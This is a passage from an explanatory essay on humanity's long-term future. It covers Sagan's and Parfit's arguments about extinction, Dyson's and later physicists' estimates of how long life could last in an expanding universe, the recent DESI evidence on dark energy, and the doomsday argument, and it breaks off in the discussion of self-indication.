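### Sagan's 500 trillion

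Schell gave no figure for the future generations, but the astronomer Carl Sagan did in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), an article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. The article reported new research, some of it his own, on what became known as nuclear winter. Burning cities would send up huge quantities of black smoke, which would absorb sunlight high in the air and leave the ground dark and cold for months. Nuclear tests had never had this effect because they were spread over many years and took place over deserts and coral islands, where there was little to burn. A temperature drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out the wheat and maize harvests of the United States. Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the American and Soviet strategic arsenals held about 18,000.

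The evidence was stronger for mass starvation than for extinction. Forty biologists who met to assess the results concluded only that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded". Sagan accepted that the worst might not happen, but thought it wise to consider it unless its probability was extremely small.

Some people had argued that the new findings changed little. Earlier estimates had put the deaths in a nuclear war at several hundred million, the world held nearly five billion people, and so extinction would be worse by a factor of about ten. Sagan replied that this counted only the people who would die in the war. He made three assumptions: the population stays constant, people live for about 100 years on average, and humanity lasts for ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. Ten million years contain

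10⁷ / 10² = 10⁵

lifetimes laid end to end. With five billion people alive at any one time, the number still to come is

5 × 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 5 × 10¹⁴,

or 500 trillion. A war that killed 500 million people would take 5 × 10⁸ lives, so by this measure extinction would be worse by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁴ / 5 × 10⁸ = 10⁶. That is Sagan's "one million times".

Sagan's result depends mostly on his assumption that humanity would last ten million years. If it lasted only a million, a common estimate for a typical species, the total would fall to 50 trillion and the ratio to 100,000. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶, reached thirty years later, is twenty times Sagan's because it allows a hundred times as long and a fifth as many people at a time. Sagan also did not reduce his total for the chance that something else would end the species before the ten million years were up.

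The future in Sagan's sum is the present world repeated a hundred thousand times, with no posthumans, no other planets and no population growth. Wells, Haldane and Bernal had cared about what our descendants would become, whereas Sagan's sum assumes only that they exist and that each of them counts, which many philosophers dispute. Sagan also listed other measures of the loss, including culture, science and the meaning that our descendants give to the lives of our ancestors.

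McMahan (1986) soon applied this point to the ethics of deterrence. Cold War arguments often focused on whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under communism or die in a nuclear war. McMahan objected that the question was too narrow, perhaps mainly because it ignored what such a war would do to future generations.

### Peace, 99 per cent and 100 per cent

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, put the same thought into a form that people still argue about. He asked readers to compare three outcomes:

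- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population;
- a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and extinction. He held that the step from the war to extinction is very much bigger than the step from peace to the war, though he believed most people would say the opposite.

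Counting only deaths gives the opposite answer. The world's population in 1984 was about 4.8 billion, so a war that killed 99 percent of people would kill some 4.75 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill only 48 million more. Parfit's reason was that survivors of the smaller war might continue civilisation, while the larger war would end it. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion more. If that billion years were a single day, the 5,000 years of recorded history would take up about 0.4 of a second.

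Parfit offered this conclusion to readers with different values. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible will see that most possible happiness lies in the future. Someone who cares more about science, art or justice can reason that the greatest achievements are probably still to come. He knew that some people would reject both arguments because they hold that one outcome cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for somebody, and an empty world is worse for nobody. In a recorded talk he called such principles "deeply mistaken", given what our successors could achieve in a billion years here and elsewhere in the galaxy, but he conceded that they are not obviously false.

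The comparison has a hidden premise, which a little algebra brings out. Let F be the value of the long future, p the chance of reaching it if there is peace, and r the chance of reaching it after a war that kills 99 per cent. Leave out the deaths in the war itself, which are small beside F if F is as large as Parfit supposed. Then

- going from peace to the 99 per cent war loses (p − r) × F;
- going from the 99 per cent war to extinction loses r × F.

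The loss from killing the final 1 per cent is larger only if r is more than half of p. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.7, so that the survivors would very probably recover, it is seven times as large and Parfit is right. If r is only 0.2, killing the first 99 per cent destroys three times as much of the expected future as killing the final 1 per cent, and the common judgement is correct, though not because of the number of deaths. Moral philosophy cannot determine how far survivors could rebuild, because that depends on soil, seeds, disease and knowledge. The cold and famine that Sagan described would make r lower than it would be after blast and radiation alone.

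### The time of perils and the hinge of history

Sagan's calculation and Parfit's comparison both show how much would be lost if humanity went extinct, but the loss would have been nearly as great in 1400. To argue that the present is decisive, a writer must also claim that the danger of extinction, or the chance of reducing it, is greater now than at other times.

Parfit made such a claim in passing in the same book. *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), his chapter on how our choices affect who will exist, opens with the claim that our duties to future generations are the most important part of ethics. His reason, which he did not defend, was that the next few centuries would matter more than any others in human history.

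Ten years later, in his book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan named this period the "time of perils". In a passage that MacAskill (2020) quotes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, Sagan describes a sequence of events that "might be a familiar progression" on many worlds. A planet forms, life appears, and intelligence evolves because it helps creatures to survive. The creatures then discover that nature has laws, and that knowledge of those laws can save or take lives on a scale never known before. "In a flash," Sagan writes, "they create world-altering contrivances." Some civilisations limit what anyone may do with the new powers and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish.

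The passage adds to the warnings of the 1980s the idea that the time of perils is temporary. If the danger stayed high, humanity would almost certainly be destroyed sooner or later, and surviving one more century would gain little. Survival now is worth far more if a safe period follows, because whoever gets through the danger keeps nearly everything that comes after. Sagan expected safety because he thought some civilisations learn restraint. Bernal had predicted the reverse in 1929, arguing that the dangers to humanity's successors would not shrink as they grew wiser, because "knowing more and wanting more they will dare more". Neither man had any evidence from a civilisation older than ours, as Sagan acknowledged by writing "might be".

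MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, and the resemblance is plain in the second volume of Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), which says "We live during the hinge of history". Parfit argued that discoveries of the past two centuries had made the world change faster than ever, and that people would soon be able to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they chose wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and our descendants could then spread through the galaxy. Parfit now attributed the importance he had claimed in 1984 to new technology, and he said when it would end. The prospect of transforming our successors also brought posthumans back into the argument. He still placed the decisive period over a few centuries rather than in this one in particular.

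Parfit made the boldest version of the claim in a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015. He said that it now seemed fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, the present might be the most critical part of both human history and the history of the universe, because only we could give rise to a galaxy-wide civilisation that lasted billions of years, with lives much better than most people have today. "And what's critical", he added, "is that we could blow it". Sagan had pictured many civilisations facing the same test, so that others could carry on if one failed, but if Parfit is right, no other civilisation could take our place.

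If we are alone, our extinction would be a greater loss, but that would be true for every generation that lives before people settle other worlds. A volcano or a disease could have ended the same future in 1902 or in the Stone Age. Being alone therefore doesn't explain why the risk should be special today.

In the talk, Parfit gave one argument that the present is a critical period. He said that human history might end soon in many ways, such as through the impact of a very large asteroid. Settling other parts of space would protect humanity against many of these dangers, so the period will be less critical once people have spread out. He also remarked that nuclear war, his own example in 1984, probably could not end human history. An asteroid is an odd example for this argument, because asteroids are no more likely to hit the Earth in this century than in any other. They support the case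 for leaving the planet eventually, but showing that the danger is unusually high now requires a threat that people have only recently created.

Apart from this, as MacAskill points out, Parfit asserted the claim in print only while discussing other subjects, without arguing for or against it. Sagan similarly told a story about how civilisations might fare, without estimating how likely ours is to survive or how long the danger will last. Philosophers began to test the claim in detail only after Parfit's death in 2017.

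## How long the universe could support life: estimates from 1979 to 2026

Parfit imagined a civilisation that lasted billions of years, and Haldane's narrator gave the galaxy 80 million million years. Whether anything could stay alive that long depends on how energy and heat behave in an ageing universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson tried to work this out with equations in *Time Without End* (1979). He complained that the few earlier papers on the end of the universe read as if the writers hoped nobody would take them seriously.

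Astronomers did not yet know whether the universe was closed or open. In the simple models of the time, a closed universe stops expanding and collapses after about 10¹¹ years, and the heat kills everything in it. An open universe expands and cools forever. Dyson preferred the open model, which he admitted was partly a philosophical bias, and worked out what would happen in it.

Dyson assumed that the laws of physics never change and that physicists already know the relevant ones. There is good evidence for the first assumption. A natural nuclear reactor ran in uranium ore at Oklo, Gabon, about two billion years ago, and the elements it left behind show that nuclear forces have changed by no more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. He had no comparable evidence for the second assumption. He also assumed, for simplicity, that protons never decay.

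| Event in an open universe | Years |
|---|---|
| The smallest stars burn out and cool | 10¹⁴ |
| Passing stars pull planets away from their suns | 10¹⁵ |
| Stars escape from their galaxies | 10¹⁹ |
| Remaining orbits shrink as they lose energy to gravitational waves | 10²⁰ |
| A black hole with the mass of the Sun evaporates | 10⁶⁴ |
| Solid rock flows like a liquid | 10⁶⁵ |
| All ordinary matter turns into iron | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

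Most of the earlier dates come from short calculations. A planet like the Earth loses its star when another star passes close enough, and the average wait is 1/(ρVσ), where ρ is the number of stars in a cubic kilometre, V is their typical speed and σ is the area of the target that the intruder has to hit. With Dyson's figures, that is

1 / (3 × 10⁻⁴¹ × 50 × 2 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²² seconds ≈ 10¹⁵ years.

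The last two dates depend on quantum tunnelling, in which a particle occasionally crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Atoms in a frozen boulder change places in this way, so over 10⁶⁵ years the boulder's own gravity pulls it into a ball. Tunnelling might also turn lumps of matter into black holes. Dyson's preferred estimate of how long this would take was 10 to the power 10²⁶ years, or a 1 followed by 10²⁶ zeros.

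### Living more slowly in the cold

Dyson thought life's survival depended on whether consciousness needs the particular molecules in our heads or only the way they are arranged. If it needs the molecules, life requires warmth and liquid water and must end when the fuel runs out. Dyson, who described himself as an optimist, assumed that the arrangement is enough. In that case, life could move into any material that suited the conditions, perhaps a computer or a cloud of electrically charged dust.

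He also needed a rule for how fast such beings would live, which he called the biological scaling hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, if a creature were copied with every energy in it and the temperature of its surroundings reduced by the same factor, the copy would be alive and have the same experience as the original, but everything in it would happen more slowly by that factor. A warm room is at about 300 kelvins (K), or degrees Celsius above absolute zero, so a copy of a person built to live at 3 K would think the same thoughts a hundred times more slowly and notice no difference.

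The equations of quantum mechanics make this plausible because they relate energy to time, but Dyson conceded that no experiment could test it. It applies to a series of different creatures, each made for its own temperature, and not to a lizard on a cold morning, whose body evolved to work when warm.

If the hypothesis is right, clock time is a poor measure of how much life a creature gets. Dyson replaced it with subjective time, which counts moments of consciousness. A person at 300 K has about one moment a second, so a creature at temperature T would have fT moments a second, where T is in kelvin and f is 1/300.

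Each moment also produces a certain amount of disorder, or entropy, which can be counted in bits. One bit at temperature T corresponds to kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. A human body gives off about 200 joules a second, so one moment of human life produces

200 / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69) ≈ 7 × 10²² bits,

which Dyson rounded to 10²³. He called this number Q, the creature's complexity. For the whole human species, then about four billion people, he put Q at 10³³.

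A creature's power consumption is the heat per moment multiplied by the number of moments per second. The first is proportional to T and so is the second, which gives

power = k f Q T².

Thought slows in proportion to temperature, but power use falls with the square of temperature, so each thought uses less energy in the cold. Cooling from 300 K to 3 K slows thought by a factor of 100 but cuts power by a factor of 10,000, so each thought uses a hundredth as much energy. A civilisation with a fixed store of fuel could apparently have as many thoughts as it liked by continuing to cool.

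### Why it would also have to sleep

Slowing down is not enough, because living things also have to get rid of their heat. Dyson proved that the power a body can radiate into space falls at least as fast as the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only as the square. Below some minimum temperature, it would therefore produce heat faster than it could lose it. That minimum is about 10⁻¹² K multiplied by Q/N, where N is the number of electrons available for radiating. He put N at 10⁴² for all living matter on the Earth, so the minimum for present-day humanity would be 10⁻²¹ K. Even at that temperature, a society would use power at a constant rate and eventually run out of fuel.

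His solution was hibernation, in which a society could live for a while, then shut down and keep radiating the heat it had built up. If it is awake for a fraction g of the time, its average heat production is g times what it would be if it were always awake, so it can reach lower temperatures by sleeping more.

In Dyson's example, g and T both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe.

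- Subjective time builds up at a rate proportional to g × T, or t^(−3/4). The running total grows as t^(1/4), which has no upper limit.
- The society uses energy at a rate proportional to g × T², or t^(−9/8). Because this exponent is below −1, the total over all future time is finite.

Any exponent between 1/3 and 1/2 would work in place of 3/8. A society following this plan would last forever. When the universe is 10,000 times its present age, the society would live at about 10 K and be awake for 3 per cent of the time.

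Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity in the 1970s could live forever on 6 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than five hours, though Dyson wrote eight. He also found that the energy of a galaxy would support a society 10²⁴ times as complex.

He also worried that a digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms would eventually fill up. He thought immortality hardly worth having if people had to erase memories of their own origins to make room for new experiences. He suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars, which observers could measure to more and more decimal places as the universe expanded. The capacity of such a memory would grow only with the logarithm of time, so each equal increase would take far longer than the last.

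### Stars, remnants and black holes

Dyson had covered the physics quickly in order to get to the biology. Adams and Laughlin (1996), in *A Dying Universe*, left life out and calculated the future of stars and galaxies in much more detail. For the lighter stars, they used the approximate rule

lifetime = 10¹⁰ years × (mass of the star / mass of the Sun)^(−α),

with α between 3 and 4. A star a tenth as heavy as the Sun has a tenth of the fuel but burns it so slowly that it lasts at least a thousand times as long, or 10¹³ years. The very smallest stars, at 8 per cent of the Sun's mass, also churn their gas from centre to surface, so they can use nearly all their hydrogen while the Sun can use only the part near its core. In the detailed simulations, such a star is still burning after 11 trillion years. About 80 per cent of all the stars that have ever formed have barely begun to age.

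New stars will also keep forming for a long time. Galaxies like ours would use up their gas in 5 to 15 billion years at the present rate, but the rate drops as the gas runs low. If the rate is proportional to the remaining gas, reducing ten billion solar masses of gas to one solar mass takes ln(10¹⁰) ≈ 23 times as long, or 120 to 350 billion years. Dying stars return some of their gas, and a little more falls in from outside the galaxy. Including these effects, Adams and Laughlin estimate that normal star formation will end between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ years from now, around when the last small stars burn out.

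They divided the future into four eras.

| Era | Years | Main source of energy | What depends on proton decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | up to 10¹⁴ | Nuclear fusion | Nothing |
| Stellar remnants | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁷ | Dark matter, then decaying protons | When the era ends |
| Black holes | 10³⁸ to 10¹⁰⁰ | Evaporating black holes | Whether stellar remnants are still there too |
| Darkness | after 10¹⁰⁰ | Almost none | What kind of matter is left |

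The remnants are mostly white dwarfs, the dense cores that stars like the Sun leave behind, and brown dwarfs, which were always too small to shine by fusion. Two brown dwarfs occasionally collide and make a new star. Adams and Laughlin's collision rate works out to roughly one every hundred billion years in our galaxy. Since small stars live for about 10¹³ years, perhaps a hundred could be shining at once. White dwarfs might also capture particles of dark matter, which would destroy one another inside and keep the star faintly warm. Each star would then produce about 400 trillion watts, or 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output, but only if dark matter consists of a type of particle that was still hypothetical when Adams and Laughlin wrote.

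Protons and neutrons make up nearly all the mass of ordinary matter, so if protons decay, every white dwarf, planet and dust grain will slowly disappear. Adams and Laughlin used 10³⁷ years as an illustrative proton lifetime. Experiments had shown only that protons last at least about 10³² years, and some theories allowed lifetimes of more than 10¹⁰⁰ years. If protons last that long, white dwarfs would outlast black holes with the mass of a star, which evaporate in about 10⁶⁵ years. The lifetime of a black hole grows with the cube of its mass, so one with the mass of a galaxy could last 10¹⁰⁰ years whether or not protons decay.

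All these dates assume that empty space is stable. It may instead be a "false vacuum", able to settle into a state of lower energy. If a small region tunnelled into that state, it would grow as a bubble at almost the speed of light, and the constants of physics would be different inside it. Anything made of atoms as we know them might not survive, and the bubble would arrive with practically no warning. The chance of such vacuum decay is proportional to e^(−S), where S depends on unknown details of the vacuum. In Adams and Laughlin's example, S must be above about 530 for the universe to have lasted this long, and reasonable guesses for S ranged from 0.5 to 30,000. Adding 2.3 to S makes the expected wait ten times as long, so this range is far too wide to give a date. Adams and Laughlin concluded that vacuum decay could happen tomorrow or in 10^(10,000) years.

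### What the discovery of 1998 changed

In 1998 astronomers studying distant exploding stars (supernovae) found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Most had expected gravity to be slowing it down. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a form of dark energy whose density stays the same as space expands. Because matter thins out as space grows, this dark energy eventually controls the expansion, and distances then double about every 12 billion years, forever.

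This did not affect the lifetimes of stars, but it made endless life harder to sustain. In Dyson's universe new galaxies kept coming into view, whereas under a cosmological constant, galaxies outside our own neighbourhood move out of reach, which limits the supply of matter and energy. The universe also stops getting colder. Signals from beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, can never reach an observer. Theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint heat, as a black hole does, at a temperature that never falls because it depends only on the cosmological constant.

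Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, put the horizon about 18 billion light years away, which gives it a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at 2.7 K and will cool below that temperature in a little over a trillion years, while small stars are still shining. They argued that no civilisation can live for ever in a universe with such a horizon, and probably not in any other kind.

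### Four objections to endless life

Under a cosmological constant, the horizon limits a civilisation to collecting a finite amount of energy. Krauss and Starkman thought the amount was finite in every expanding universe. A machine that gathers matter from ever greater distances has to pull it in by gravity, and the expansion eventually overcomes that pull. In the one case where it doesn't, the matter and any civilisation relying on it end up in a giant black hole. Krauss and Starkman found similar limits on collecting radiation.

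On its own this does little damage to Dyson, who needed only a finite store. The store could also last a very long time without any hibernation. The visible universe holds roughly the mass of 10²² Suns, and converting one Sun entirely into energy would yield 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. Eight billion people giving off 200 watts each could live on the total for

10²² × 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ / (1.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 10⁵⁷ seconds,

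or between 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰ years. Nobody could gather all of it, but Krauss and Starkman themselves allow more than 10⁵⁰ years for life that uses energy as we do.

The temperature floor is a more serious problem. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. That minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and a hundredth of that at 3 K. Computing need not release any heat if it goes slowly enough and never discards information, but a mind with a limited memory has to forget things to learn new ones.

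Suppose a civilisation erases the same number of bits in every stage of its history and halves its temperature after each stage. If the first stage costs one unit of energy, the whole of its endless future costs

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 units.

With a temperature floor, the energy needed for each stage eventually stops falling, so any finite store runs out. At 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K each bit takes about 2 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so the 6 × 10³⁰ joules that Dyson thought would last for ever would be enough for at most 3 × 10⁸³ bits. A society that uses 10³³ bits a moment would have 3 × 10⁵⁰ moments, or about 10⁴³ years as its members would experience them. The horizon's heat cannot make up the shortfall, because cooling a body below the floor takes more energy than the body could supply as it warmed up again.

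A hibernating civilisation would also need an alarm clock to wake it. The clock must run throughout the hibernation, so it uses energy and gives off heat, and it faces the same minimum temperature as the civilisation. Even a clock that used almost no energy would be a finite machine, and random quantum events would eventually break it. Krauss and Starkman point out that nobody would be awake to repair it, so the hibernation would continue. A civilisation could delay this for an enormous time by building spare clocks or sleeping in shifts, but with a finite supply of parts it could not eliminate the risk of failure.

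Their most general objection is that if thinking is a kind of computation, a finite being can have only a finite number of thoughts. An object that does something irreversible gives off heat and drops to a lower energy level. To keep doing this for ever, it would need an endless series of lower levels, but a finite object has a lowest level, called its ground state.

Freese and Kinney replied in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002) that two of these objections depend on dark energy being exactly constant. The ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density is called w. If w is −1, the density never changes. If w is slightly higher, the density falls as space expands. At w = −0.9, doubling all distances reduces it by about a fifth. The expansion still accelerates if w is below −1/3, but the horizon keeps growing and its temperature falls in proportion to 1/t.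 That is faster than the t^(−3/8) cooling in Dyson's plan, so the horizon's temperature never stops hibernating life from cooling further.

Freese and Kinney answered the argument about energy levels in the same way. The size of the horizon sets the lowest energy available, so in a universe with a growing horizon, new and lower energy levels keep becoming available. They called this answer speculative, and were unsure whether a system that keeps gaining levels still counts as finite. It also doesn't solve the alarm clock problem. They accepted that no new material for memory can arrive while the expansion is speeding up, so even if life goes on, "any individual is doomed to mortality". An endless life with a finite memory would eventually have to repeat itself or forget.

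The dispute over endless life thus turned partly on something astronomers could measure, namely whether w is exactly −1.

### Is dark energy weakening?

The best measurements come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. That distance has since stretched to about 480 million light years, and astronomers use it as a ruler. Its apparent size at different points in cosmic history shows how fast space was expanding at the time.

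Most analyses describe the result with the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe compared with today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined DESI's second data release with the full six years of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, and with measurements of the heat left over from the Big Bang. They found w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.63. With those values w was about −1.14 when the universe was half its present size and passed −1 roughly four billion years ago. Dark energy would have been growing denser until then and has been thinning out since, which is what people mean when they say that it may be weakening.

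Physicists state the strength of such evidence in sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a disagreement of at least 3 sigma about once in 370 tries and one of at least 4.2 sigma about once in 37,000. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before announcing a discovery. In *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, Bamonti (2026) reports that DESI's second release disagrees with constant dark energy by 3.1 sigma when combined with measurements of the heat left over from the Big Bang. Adding supernova data changes this to 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three catalogues is used.

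The highest figure attracted the most attention but has since fallen. It relied on a catalogue that combined distant supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey with nearby ones from several older surveys. An error between the two groups of a few hundredths of a magnitude, or a few per cent in brightness, can look like a change in dark energy. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that recalibration with better reference stars and an improved treatment of colour lowered the result from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. Abbott and colleagues get 3.0 sigma from their full combination and 2.6 without supernovae. When they leave out one type of evidence at a time, the result stays between 2.3 and 3.2 sigma and always points in the same direction.

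Kim, Mota and Tamosiunas (2026), in *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal*, think even this may be generous. DESI tests the same hypothesis with each new release, and anyone who keeps testing will eventually get a striking result by luck. Their statistic, the e-value, averages no more than 1 if dark energy is constant, so a value of 20 or more should occur at most one time in twenty. Using DESI's ruler alone, with the other properties of the universe held fixed, they get an e-value of 34 for the second release, but the average for the first two releases is 17.5. Most of the evidence comes from one group of bright red galaxies. Without that group, the e-value for the second release is only 0.49, which slightly favours constant dark energy. But the results depend heavily on the values assumed for the background universe, with one choice giving 8.7 and another 1,417.

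The next DESI release should show whether the measurement from that group of galaxies was a fluke. If the measurement moves back towards the prediction for a cosmological constant, little of DESI's own signal will remain. If it stays where it is and measurements at neighbouring distances start to agree with it, the case against a cosmological constant will no longer depend on supernova calibration. Kim and colleagues have fixed in advance how much weight the new release will get in their average, so nobody can adjust the weight to suit the result.

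Even a 5-sigma result would not identify the cause. Bamonti points out that the ruler measures only how the universe has expanded, and that a change in the law of gravity could produce exactly the same expansion history as a change in dark energy. The formula for w is also no guide to the future, because physicists chose it for its convenient fit to the past and no theory requires dark energy to keep following it. If dark energy did keep following it, the values above would give w = −0.19 when the universe has doubled in size, and the expansion would no longer be speeding up.

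### A collapse in 20 billion years

To predict the universe's future, physicists need a model of dark energy. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) propose that dark energy combines a negative cosmological constant, which pulls space together, with the energy of an extremely light particle called an axion, which pushes space apart for now. The axion behaves like a ball on a slope. The rapid expansion of the early universe held it in place, and it has recently begun to roll down.

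If the total energy density today is 1, matter contributes 0.28, the axion 2.33 and the negative constant −1.61. Matter and the axion's energy thin out as space grows, but the constant does not, and expansion stops when the three add up to zero. A rough version of the sum treats the axion as ordinary matter from now on:

(0.28 + 2.33)/a³ − 1.61 = 0, so a ≈ 1.17.

The universe would then grow by only another 17 per cent. In the full calculation, the axion takes time to roll, so the universe grows by 69 per cent before it stops expanding about 11 billion years from now. It then shrinks, slowly at first, and collapses completely about 20 billion years from now, at an age of 33 billion years.

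The date is much less certain than it looks, because many other values fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting ones Luu and colleagues used. The average of the acceptable values gives a total lifespan of 40 billion years. A cosmological constant of zero, under which the universe would never collapse, is also compatible with the data. Luu and colleagues worked from the evidence when it stood at 4.2 sigma. Their model doesn't allow w to drop below −1, so if later data confirm that it once did, that would be evidence against the model.

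A collapse would rule out endless life, even for beings who could think faster as the universe got hotter. Dyson had already found that an infinite number of moments of thought could not fit into the time left in a closed universe. A collapse would also end the era of stars about 5,000 times sooner than the estimate of 10¹⁴ years.

### From secure to speculative

The predictions in this literature deserve very different amounts of confidence. In order, from the most secure:

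1. **Stars will shine for trillions of years if the universe keeps expanding.** This follows from nuclear physics that astronomers can check against stars of every size.
2. **Stellar remnants and black holes will provide some energy long after that.** The remnants will exist, but how long they last depends on the proton, and the later dates depend on black holes evaporating as theory predicts.
3. **Minds could live on that energy in extreme cold, for 10⁵⁰ years or more.** The energy is there, but nobody knows whether consciousness can run on other materials, or whether any society could keep its machines in repair for so long.
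4. **The universe will collapse in about 20 billion years.** This takes one model of dark energy and one set of values for it, fitted to a signal that may turn out to be a mistake.
5. **Life could go on for ever.** Dark energy would have to thin out without ever reversing the expansion, Dyson's untested scaling hypothesis would have to hold, and an alarm clock would have to work every time.

Vacuum decay is not on the list because nobody can put a useful probability on it. Unless it destroys us first, premise 1 holds under all of these predictions. Even if the universe collapses in 20 billion years, the time left is four million times the length of recorded history.

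## The doomsday argument: whether our early position shows that the future is short

Some physicists and philosophers think we already have evidence that humanity's future will be short, even though physics allows a very long one. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 200 trillion people will ever live, everyone alive today is among the first 0.05 per cent. If only 200 billion will, we are near the middle. The doomsday argument is that our place in the order of births is evidence for a short future, because being born this early would be a remarkable coincidence if the future were huge but unsurprising if it were short.

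The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to publish it, in 1989. The astrophysicist Richard Gott independently developed a version that uses time instead of births and published it in 1993.

### Gott's estimate

Gott's method needs only the age of a thing. As Gott (2007) explains in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, if you observe something at a moment that is not special, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95 per cent of its existence. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of its life is over and 39/40 is still to come, so its future is 39 times as long as its past. At the end of the stretch, its future is 1/39 as long as its past. Gott took our species to be 200,000 years old, which gives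 a range from

200,000 / 39 ≈ 5,100 years to 200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years.

By the same reasoning, the chance that the future will be more than Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). Another billion years is 5,000 times as long as our past, so the chance that we last that long is about one in 5,000.

Gott also applied the method to births and got a much gloomier result. Taking 70 billion births so far, he put the upper limit at 2.7 trillion more, which would take only 19,000 years at the birth rate of the time. Counting births, the chance of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would be about one in 140,000, which is slightly too low for them to dominate the expected-value sum given earlier, though one in 5,000 would have been high enough. The assumption that our position is not special does not settle whether to count years or births.

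The method also assumes that we know nothing more useful than the thing's age. Gott would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see its beginning. He accepts that records of similar things can give a narrower range, but no such records exist for intelligent species. To test the method, he applied it to the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. It was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case undecided, so its success rate was very close to the expected 95 per cent.

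This is good evidence that the rule works for a mixed group of things observed on an arbitrary date, but weaker evidence about a single case where we know more. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, gives the example of a radioactive nucleus, which is equally likely to decay in the next hour however old it is. He also objects to Gott's starting assumption, which gives equal probability to every tenfold range of lifetimes, up to a limit of 10^(5,000,000) years. Under that assumption, the newly built Berlin Wall had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years. Olum thinks a sensible forecast for humanity has two peaks, one for destruction fairly soon and one for very long survival after people settle the galaxy, and neither has much to do with the age of our species.

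### The Bayesian version

Leslie's version starts with your existing beliefs about the future and revises them by Bayes's rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You choose an urn by tossing a coin and draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing it was 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000 from the large one, so the odds are now 100 to 1 that you chose the small urn.

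Now suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that 200 billion people will ever live and a 95 per cent chance that 200 trillion will. You are roughly the 100-billionth. If you were equally likely to have any place in the order, the chance of having yours is 1,000 times higher under the smaller total. The probability of the smaller total becomes

0.05 × 1,000 / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) = 50 / 50.95 ≈ 0.98.

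The calculation raises the probability from 5 per cent to 98 per cent. At about 130 million births a year, the remaining 100 billion people would be born within 800 years. The calculation gives no particular reason to expect the end in this century, and it is also consistent with a long future in which very few people are born.

The phrase "equally likely to have any place" expresses the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers like you. (Mogensen uses a similar idea in *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), but starts from how important we seem to be instead of how early we are.) A common objection is that you could not have been born at another time, because anyone with different parents would not be you. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) answers that something can be surprising even if it could not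 have been otherwise. For example, a card player who believes that everything happens by necessity should still suspect cheating after seeing ten royal flushes in a row.

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, worked out several strange consequences of self-sampling. In one example, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer comes, they will be the first two of billions of people, which self-sampling makes extremely improbable. Adam should therefore be almost certain that a deer will come. Bostrom accepts this conclusion but denies that Adam can make the deer come. He argues that good probabilistic reasoning will always mislead a few people in unusual positions.

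### Self-indication and its cost

The best-known reply is the self-indication assumption, which Dennis Dieks proposed in 1992. It treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. The odds of the smaller total against the larger then change as follows:

- before considering your existence, 5 to 95;
- after learning that you exist, 5 to 95,000, because the larger total has 1,000 times as many people;
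- after learning your place in the order, 5,000 to 95,000, which is 5 to 95 again.

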